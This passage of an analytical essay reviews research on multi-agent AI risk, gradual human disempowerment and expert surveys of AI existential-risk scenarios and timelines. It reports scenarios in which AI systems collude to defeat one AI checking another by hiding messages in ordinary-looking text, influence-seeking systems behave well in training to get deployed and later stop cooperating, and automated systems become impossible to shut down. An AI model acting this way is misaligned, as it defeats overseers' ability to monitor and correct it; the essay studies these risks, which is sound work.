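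Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be enough. They hope the layers will fail for different reasons, so one catches what another misses. They also suggest that a network might be easier to govern than one powerful system, because regulators can inspect transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a single system. This is plausible for agents that stay inside the market, but many of the proposed measures are undeveloped, and agents already work on the open internet.

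Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, arguing that networks of specialists have a mathematical advantage over a single model. A single model trained on many tasks must settle on the internal values that work best on average. If each task has different ideal values, the single model will do worse on each task than a specialist would. They call this the "average trap".

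They then compare how quickly errors shrink as training data grow. Let N be the number of training examples, K the number of specialists, D the number of dimensions in which the whole problem varies, and d the number for its hardest part. Leaving out constants, they get

error of one model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of K specialists ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

Because d is much smaller than D, the specialists' error falls faster as the number of examples grows. Even under its own assumptions, though, the result holds only when there are enough data. Suppose D is 20, d is 5 and K is 10. With a million examples, the formulas give an error of 0.50 for the single model and 0.63 for the specialists. With a trillion examples, the errors are 0.25 and 0.04.

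A bigger problem is that the comparison is uneven. Liao and colleagues assume that real tasks have a simple underlying structure, but they let only the specialists use it, not the single model. A large network can also find structure in its data, and mixture-of-experts models send each input to specialised parts of the network. Liao and colleagues accept that such models fit the simplest version of their theory, so a single model can gain much of the advantage.

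They also assume that someone has divided the tasks perfectly, that each task's error varies smoothly around its ideal values, and that inputs almost always reach the right specialist. They do estimate how much sending work to the wrong agent worsens the results, and conclude that there is a best number of agents. But they expect one part of the formula to shrink as K rises, even though it is proportional to K. It can shrink only if dividing the work further also makes the hardest part simpler, which the formula doesn't include.

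Unlike the separately trained specialists in the proof, many real agents are copies of the same model with different instructions and tools. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that adding agents often makes current systems less reliable, which they attribute to poorly designed connections. The case for patchwork AGI therefore rests more on costs and access to tools than on this mathematics.

### How interaction does harm

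Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, although the systems will increasingly interact with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways these interactions can go wrong, depending on the agents' goals and on whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without the special training. Because the researchers gave the models clashing rules and no chance to agree on one, the experiment shows that such failures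 are possible but doesn't measure how often they would happen on real roads. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except in split-second decisions.

Conflict arises when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This broad definition includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Suppose ten companies share a fishing ground, and each lets an AI agent decide whether to send an extra boat. Each extra boat earns its owner $10,000 but reduces every company's future catch by $2,000. Each agent sees a net gain of $8,000 for its owner and sends the boat. When all ten do so, each company earns $10,000 but loses $20,000, so every owner is $10,000 worse off even though every agent served its owner faithfully.

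Making the agents more obedient would not solve this problem. Hammond and colleagues say that delegating to more advanced agents could make conflicts faster and larger, because the rivalry that causes a conflict also gives each side a reason to automate. They also note that AI could help by finding compromises and checking that everyone keeps to an agreement.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that we want to compete. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating. Collusion could also weaken AI safety. Some developers plan to use one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two cooperate. One way the systems might do so, according to Hammond and colleagues, is by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

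A large number of agents can also be either a protection or a danger, depending on whether they fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

At least one agent will fail on most days, but the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million, and the chance that all 1,000 do is negligible.

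Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and their only flaw is one that they share. Each day there is a 0.1% chance that something triggers the flaw and every agent fails at once. The average is still one failure per day, but the company would see nothing wrong on 99.9% of days. Over a year, the chance of a total failure is about 31%. The company could learn very little about this risk from several months without a failure, and replacing a failed agent with another copy would not help.

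Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and failures can also spread from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues use the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped drive a sudden plunge in American share prices that mostly reversed within the hour. The crash is good evidence that fast systems can amplify each other's reactions without anyone intending it. But the market recovered because the rest of society was working normally. For such an accident to become an existential catastrophe, something would have to prevent recovery, and the accounts of gradual loss of control are attempts to explain what that could be.

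### Losing control without an attack

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano tells a two-part story of AI failure and rejects the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity.

In the first part, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Reported crimes are easier to count than actual safety is to measure, and discouraging victims from reporting can lower the count. A company's stated profits are also easier to raise than its usefulness. At first people notice such failures and improve the measures. Over time, AI systems get better at meeting each new target while people find it harder to judge the results. Society still appears to be making progress by its own statistics, but human reasoning has less and less influence on its direction.

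The second part is about systems that try to gain influence. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training, because that gets it deployed, so developers could spread many of them through the economy without knowing it. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts the usual controls. Some systems stop cooperating, which weakens the controls on others, and the failures spread until people can't recover. He calls this the "bang". It fits the idea of losing control without an attack less well than the first part does, because AI systems could use force if armies are mostly automated by then. But the danger is still distributed, because no single system needs to plan or win the contest for control.

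In his 2021 essay "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, describes a scenario in which firms adopt AI tools to advise managers, then let the tools manage staff, and eventually automate nearly every job up to the chief executive's. Firms that refuse lose to their competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web", which grows very efficiently but depends less and less on human customers. By the time people are certain that it is harming them, they rely on it for their basic needs and can't shut it down. It gradually uses up or destroys things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

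Critch mainly argues that replacing any one company or AI system would change little, because competition would push its successor into the same role. His claim that companies would stop depending on people needs the most support, because today a firm that ignores its customers goes bankrupt, and its shareholders can replace the management.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, which are sudden, dire events, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms build up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None of these would end civilisation alone, but together they weaken its ability to cope with shocks. For example, a country can usually survive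 a long power cut if people trust official advice and the police, and shops have stock. The same power cut could set off a wider breakdown if AI-made falsehoods have destroyed that trust and mass unemployment has exhausted public funds.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that requires no breakdown. It suggests that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but that it may matter even more that these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because companies need their work. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them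 a reason to educate people and listen to them. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

Culture has a similar limit, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it would usually die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas without human help, an idea could survive no matter how much it harmed people.

Once AI can do nearly all this work more cheaply, the systems no longer need people. A firm that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that does not, and a government that relies on human officials fears falling behind its rivals. This can happen even if nobody wants it and every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

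Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people may live well but no longer decide where society is going. For example, if an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share spent on what people want falls from 90% to 10%, people get 100 units instead of 90. They are better off but have no say over the other 900. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss of human potential.

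Kasirzadeh's account ends in collapse, while theirs could end in an economy that runs smoothly without serving people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "gradual loss of control" for both accounts. It defines the term as a process in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But in its worked example, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, which requires no critical event.

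### Would one actor come to dominate?

Power might not stay spread across many AI systems. Accelerating progress could widen the lead of a well-organised group of agents as much as that of a single system. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one group could gain enough resources to outcompete the rest of the market and then resist correction. They recommend limits on how much power and computing any group can hold, and extra inspections for groups that seem to be seeking power. But they admit that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture the central infrastructure needed to enforce those limits.

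Cheap specialists and rapid copying would push the other way, by letting smaller competitors survive, and no one knows which force would be stronger.

Power can also be more concentrated than the number of agents suggests. Hammond and colleagues point out that training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is easy, so a developer can spread the cost over millions of copies. Thousands of apparently independent businesses might then rely on a few developers, any of which could change the behaviour of all its customers' agents with an update. Like the 1,000 agents above, such an economy would be vulnerable to a shared flaw. It would also be vulnerable to a developer that wanted to use its position to gain control. If that developer succeeded, the process described by the distributed account would lead to the outcome that the centralised account predicts.

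### Would institutions adapt?

Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In their scenarios, one harm reinforces another, but people rarely organise to stop it. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to Hollywood writers, who went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier groups were. He also thinks the European Union's labour protections could soften the loss of jobs, while the Chinese government can control how companies deploy AI. So he expects events to follow different paths in different places.

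Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people might notice the problem but doubt that this would be enough. Companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws would make them richer still. Automated police and surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that institutions would keep each other in check. If a government supported unemployed citizens with taxes on AI companies, it would protect their incomes but weaken them politically, because they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

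Jedlička is right that gradual decline without serious resistance is unlikely. His examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, since he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also thinks the worst disruption might come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, perhaps before the technology can do what they fear. Serious harm could therefore be just as likely even if people do resist.

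AI might help institutions adapt. If everyone had a loyal and capable AI adviser, the advisers could warn people that they were losing influence and help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient. In the fishing example, each company may know that overfishing will ruin it, but it still loses money if it alone holds back. Good advice helps only if the companies can also make and enforce an agreement. AI could make this easier by monitoring who complies. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether governments set up such agreements while they still have the power to enforce them.

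They would also need to recognise the problem in time, and wages may be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. They suggest tracking more direct signs of human influence, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular culture that people still create.

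### Is the loss permanent?

Kulveit and colleagues describe people's loss of influence as "effectively irreversible" because an automated state and economy could keep going without meeting basic human needs. Tyrannies and destructive ideologies have taken control away from people before, and most of those people or their descendants eventually got some of it back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those regimes always depended on humans, so a system that could not meet their basic needs eventually collapsed.

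The argument is persuasive if AI has replaced people almost everywhere, including in the army, the police and the maintenance of power stations and computer factories. It is much weaker before then. While AI systems still need human technicians and officials can still disobey, people could reverse course, though with some losses. But they might not want to while AI is making many of them richer, and they might not be able to later.

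For the loss of control to be permanent, it would also have to happen nearly everywhere. A large country that kept people in charge could show others an alternative and perhaps help them regain control. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic competition to make holding out difficult, because the country would risk falling behind. But nuclear-armed countries can survive large economic gaps with their rivals, and some governments may limit AI to protect their own power. A gradual loss of control could well be hard to reverse, but it would be permanent only if automation were almost complete and every major holdout failed.

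## Surveys that ask which scenario would cause the catastrophe

Very few researchers have asked experts to compare how likely these scenarios are. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett did so in August 2020 for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios, or an "other" option, was to have been the cause. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so the answers show what one community believed in 2020 and are not a current forecast.

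| Scenario | Description given to respondents, slightly condensed |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination", and the future contains very little of what we value |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Developers accidentally train multiple AIs to seek influence. Once capable enough, the AIs fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
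| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of the goals people care about, and we permanently lose some influence over the future (excluding the two cases above) |
| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. The immediate cause is deliberate human action with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons |
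| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI and cause an existential catastrophe (excluding the wars above) |

The "Superintelligence" scenario is the centralised account with a rogue AI, and the two parts of Christiano's essay belong to the distributed account. The list had no separate entry for a small group seizing power with obedient AI, so researchers who feared this had to put it under misuse or "other".

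### What the researchers answered

None of the five scenarios stood out. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each, and 20% for "other". But respondents disagreed a lot, and every option got 70% or more from at least one of them. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean answer was 13 percentage points. That is almost half of the roughly 28 points it would have been if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

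Clarke and colleagues also report that 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, which left 70% or more for the remaining options. A larger share, 96%, gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, but this is less informative because when six shares add up to 100%, at least one has to be below 17%. Most respondents favoured some scenarios over others, but the median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had picked their answers at random and 6 meant that they were as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair dice.

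Some 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt a sudden takeover, but Clarke and colleagues point out that they may instead have come to think other scenarios more likely to happen first. A scenario's share of the total risk can fall even if its own probability stays the same. Suppose a researcher once gave rogue superintelligence a 4% chance and all other AI catastrophes together another 4%, so its share was half. If she later raises the others to 12% and leaves superintelligence at 4%, its share drops to a quarter.

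### Why the medians do not add up to 100%

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. Medians need not add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. For example, three researchers might divide 100% among three scenarios, with one answering 80, 10 and 10, another 10, 80 and 10, and the last 10, 10 and 80. The median for every scenario is then 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. The mean for every scenario is 33.3%, and the means add up to 100%.

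In the 2020 survey, the means were 15% to 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other", which add up to at least 100%. The total may be slightly over 100% because Clarke and colleagues told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a slightly different group.

Adding medians is therefore a poor way to find out what the group thought about several scenarios together. The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three scenarios with misaligned AI, but the separate medians for those scenarios add up to less than 40%. Samuel Martin makes this mistake in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* when he adds the medians for the other three options (war, misuse and "other") and gets about 40%. If each person's answers added up to 100%, the median for those three together must also be 50%, because whatever a respondent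 did not give to misaligned AI went to them. So the group thought about half of the danger came from something other than misaligned AI.

### What "other" contained

The most popular option was "other", which had no description. Clarke and colleagues say that most of the scenarios respondents wrote in had no public write-up. Martin, who had access to all of these comments, found several recurring themes. Some respondents feared that automated infrastructure would become fragile and suffer cascading failures. Others described a slow erosion of values, institutions and human abilities, or AI systems that did what people asked but still caused unexpected harm. A few imagined a world permanently locked into a bad social order. Much of this resembles the accounts of gradual disempowerment that researchers published years later, so the large share for "other" probably reflected more than uncertainty.

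Part of it may come from the wording, though. Clarke and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AGI, built in time, would have prevented. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear. The question therefore covers catastrophes that AI could have prevented as well as those it causes, and nobody knows how many respondents read it that way.

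The scenarios also overlap, despite the exclusions in their descriptions. A government might start a war because it fears a rival's AI, then lose control of its own AI during the fighting. Two researchers could both expect this sequence but assign it to different scenarios. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn readers to treat the results with caution.

### From a share to an overall probability

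These percentages are conditional, so one has to multiply each by the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance and the scenario a 12.5% share gets

10% × 12.5% = 1.25%

or 1 in 80. As it happens, 10% was also the median when Clarke and colleagues asked for the overall probability, while the mean was 23%. Multiplying that mean by a mean share of 15% to 18% gives 3.5% to 4%, about three times the figure from the medians.

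Neither result necessarily matches what the respondents believed on average, because those who think a catastrophe likely may favour different scenarios from those who don't. Suppose one researcher gives the catastrophe a 50% chance and "Superintelligence" a 60% share, while four others each give the catastrophe a 5% chance and "Superintelligence" a 10% share. Their mean overall probability is 14% and their mean share is 20%, which multiply to 2.8%. The first researcher's own figure for "Superintelligence" is 30% and the others' is 0.5%, so the true mean is 6.4%. The correct method is to multiply each person's two figures and then average the results. Outsiders can't do this for the 2020 survey, because Clarke and colleagues published only a shortened version of the results. Combining the survey's shares with the 5% median from AI authors would be even worse, because that median comes from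 different people answering a different question.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the multiplication is valid even if the scenarios influence each other. It also shows that a catastrophe humanity might survive requires one more factor, the chance that a permanent outcome follows. If such a catastrophe has a 20% chance, and there is a 75% chance of avoiding any permanent outcome afterwards, the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is 20% × 25% = 5%. The full risk also includes permanent losses that happen without a preceding disaster, as in gradual disempowerment.

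The overall probability of catastrophe is at least as uncertain as each scenario's share of it. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (about 38%) answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He also asked how likely this loss of value was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%, with answers ranging from 2% to 98%.

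That second question is close to the misaligned-AI half of the 2020 survey. Half of a 10% overall risk is 5%. Bensinger's survey, done in a similar community less than a year later, found a median of 30%, about six times as high. Some of the gap is due to MIRI staff, who tend to be very pessimistic. Their median answer was 70%, and they made up 5 of the 27 respondents who gave an affiliation, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. But the median was still 26% among people who named some other employer.

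Bensinger suggested that another cause may be the list of answers Clarke and colleagues offered, which had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90% and so could have made low answers look normal. His own survey could have erred toward high answers, since he had just argued in public that the risk was high and some recipients had followed the debate. The samples are too small to show how much each factor mattered.

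### The closest later surveys

No later survey of experts seems to have repeated the 2020 question. The closest is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), which covers 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk. In February 2026, their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The organisers also asked where the field should put less or more effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. AI-enabled takeover by humans, which the 2020 question did not list separately, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

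A person may think misaligned AI more dangerous and still send the next researcher to a more neglected problem, so these scores are not a ranking of likelihood. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. Those who gave AGI an even chance by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned towards less. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

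Other surveys address this question less directly. In late 2022, 107 of 229 people with knowledge of AI governance estimated overall risk for Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, but the think tank shares the results only on request. The 2026 Delphi panel judged how severe the harm would be in each of 24 risk domains, but not what chain of events would cause it.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* repeated a version of the question with 241 language models instead of experts. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of their answers and competitive pressure 10%, while almost none chose malicious use. The way the question was asked may explain why the models appear to agree far more than the experts did in 2020. Each model could name only one cause, and "loss of control" covers most of what the 2020 survey divided into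 three scenarios. If every expert had given those three scenarios a combined 50% and split the rest among the others, all of them would have picked loss of control when limited to one answer.

### Does knowing the arguments make experts more worried?

Most respondents to these surveys already worked on AI risk, so their answers can't explain why many other AI researchers are unconcerned. Field (2025) surveyed a broader group in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and said how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The survey defined AGI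 as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people responded to both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who regard it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want more caution. But the evidence for two separate camps is thin. Field shows that answers to certain statements are correlated, which would also happen if researchers were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed.

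The less worried respondents were also less familiar with AI safety terms. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" (Bostrom's argument about shared intermediate goals) or knew only the name. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

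Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states this more firmly, citing him as showing that the disagreement "follows partly from" differences in exposure. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern could just as well come before their reading. The audience at the Harvard event, for example, was very worried before anyone spoke.

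The link is also modest. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one. This accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. A handful of people could have produced most of the correlation. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a single fellowship, and their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for instance), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They disagreed that the risks are overstated far more than the academics did, by about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). If they also knew the term better than the other respondents by 1.8 standard deviations, those seven alone would create a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among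 everyone else.

Field tested cause and effect by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then having them rate the statements again. Opinions barely changed, and he found no statistically significant effect. This is some evidence against ignorance as the explanation, but reading a short extract doesn't give someone knowledge of a field. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could only have detected a large effect.

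Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the idea predicts. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to blame their fear on ignorance of how AI works. Worried people may be more likely to learn about AI safety, and this explanation fits Field's data at least as well as the explanation that people are unworried because they know little about it. An experiment to distinguish the two would need to teach AI safety properly to a random half of a large group of machine-learning researchers, then compare the two halves' views some months later.

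## Large surveys of AI authors: how likely and how soon

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has come closest to polling machine-learning researchers as a whole. Katja Grace and her colleagues ran almost the same survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, so the four surveys are best read as one long study. They published the newest answers in September 2026, almost two years after collecting them.

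Portfolio reports that, for that wave, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. These researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, and the mean 18.3%.

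Some 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, compared with 49% in 2016. They disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current speed. Support for "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023.

### When machines could do everything

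In each wave, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and others estimated when they could do the same for every occupation.

| Wave | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance for all occupations by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
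| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the new venues don't explain the shift.

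Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay, and the average forecast moved only one year earlier. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Respondents expected AI to manage most of the tasks within a decade, which left less room for these forecasts to move. But the contrast suggests that many researchers had changed their general expectations about AI more than their view of any one skill.

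The researchers' individual answers were also as scattered in 2023 as in 2022. The margin of error around the average forecast narrowed, but Grace and colleagues point out that this is because the larger sample made the estimate of the average more precise.

Expectations may have moved again since then. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive. Playtech reports that 22.3% thought it already had, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five, so 66% put AGI no later than 2031. The sample is small, and the poll's definition of AGI is much easier to meet than the definition of HLMI. Also, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents who expect AGI soon must also expect the breakthrough soon.

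### Why occupations come decades after tasks

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in all four survey waves it has been at least 56 years later.

AI Impacts put the two questions to separate random groups, so the gap doesn't show that any respondent contradicted herself. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but the lead-up to the questions differed in two ways. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the occupations group may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The occupations group had also just given dates for automating the work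 of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

In a third question, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level 19 years after 2023. The direct questions gave 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations. The 19- and 24-year results are close, but this is weak evidence that they are right, since both come from the same community and could share the same mistakes.

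Calculating the dates also requires judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining those curves into one. The gamma curve that AI Impacts uses has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three of a person's points. It also always climbs towards 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never happen.

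Both questions produced earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, and earlier dates again in 2024. Because the direction doesn't depend on the wording, the trend is more informative than any single date. Quoting 2042 without mentioning 2098 still presents only the more dramatic half of the result.

Even a correct date for HLMI would not show when catastrophe might happen. One commenter on AI Impacts' LessWrong post summarizing the 2023 results argued that AI could kill everyone before anyone had seen HLMI. The objection is fair for both accounts of how harm would come. A system could be excellent at AI research or biology and still be unable to wire a house, and a gradual loss of influence could be well advanced before machines could do the last few jobs.

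### Would superintelligence follow quickly?

In the 2023 wave, AI authors answered direct questions about parts of the centralised account. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, but the data are from October 2023. One question summarised the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median answer was that this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

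Respondents gave more cautious answers when Grace and colleagues asked about speed in a different way. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. For a dramatic acceleration in global technological progress, the medians were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The typical respondent therefore took the possibility of sudden change seriously but thought slower change more likely. That weakens the case for the second step of the centralised account, in which one project pulls ahead.

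Respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was an even chance or higher for every trait, including those related to trustworthiness and self-direction, except taking actions to gain power. Grace and colleagues call this arguably the most sinister trait on the list, since a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on it. Respondents disagreed about this trait, however, and a below-even chance of power-seeking systems is compatible with a 5% or 10% chance of disaster.

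### Four ways to ask about extinction

In 2023, every respondent who finished the survey was given two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In the first, respondents had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second had three versions, and each respondent saw one, chosen at random.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
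|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI, if built, turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. A difference of four percentage points between random groups of this size could be chance. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine. Either way, the answers don't look like careful calculations, because someone who thought that war or misuse made up much of the danger should have given a distinctly lower number to the narrower question.

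The medians also exaggerate small differences. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so few say 7% or 8%, and the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half the group has answered 10% or more. This happened between the first two rows of the table and again between the last two waves. Across the three extinction versions combined, the share of authors who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in December 2024. The median for the general question doubled in that time, but its mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

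*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The high answers pull the mean well above the median. In the newest wave, 26% of researchers gave a probability of at least 25%. If their answers averaged 50%, they would account for 13 of the 18 percentage points in the mean.

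The mean was much lower when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes than when they answered the general question (9% compared with 16.2%), although both medians were 5%. Having to consider good and neutral outcomes within the same 100% may have lowered the highest answers. The five-outcome question also assumed that HLMI would exist, but that should have raised the answers, if anything.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Both figures fell even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. A separate team's 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences found a median of 2% for "extremely bad".

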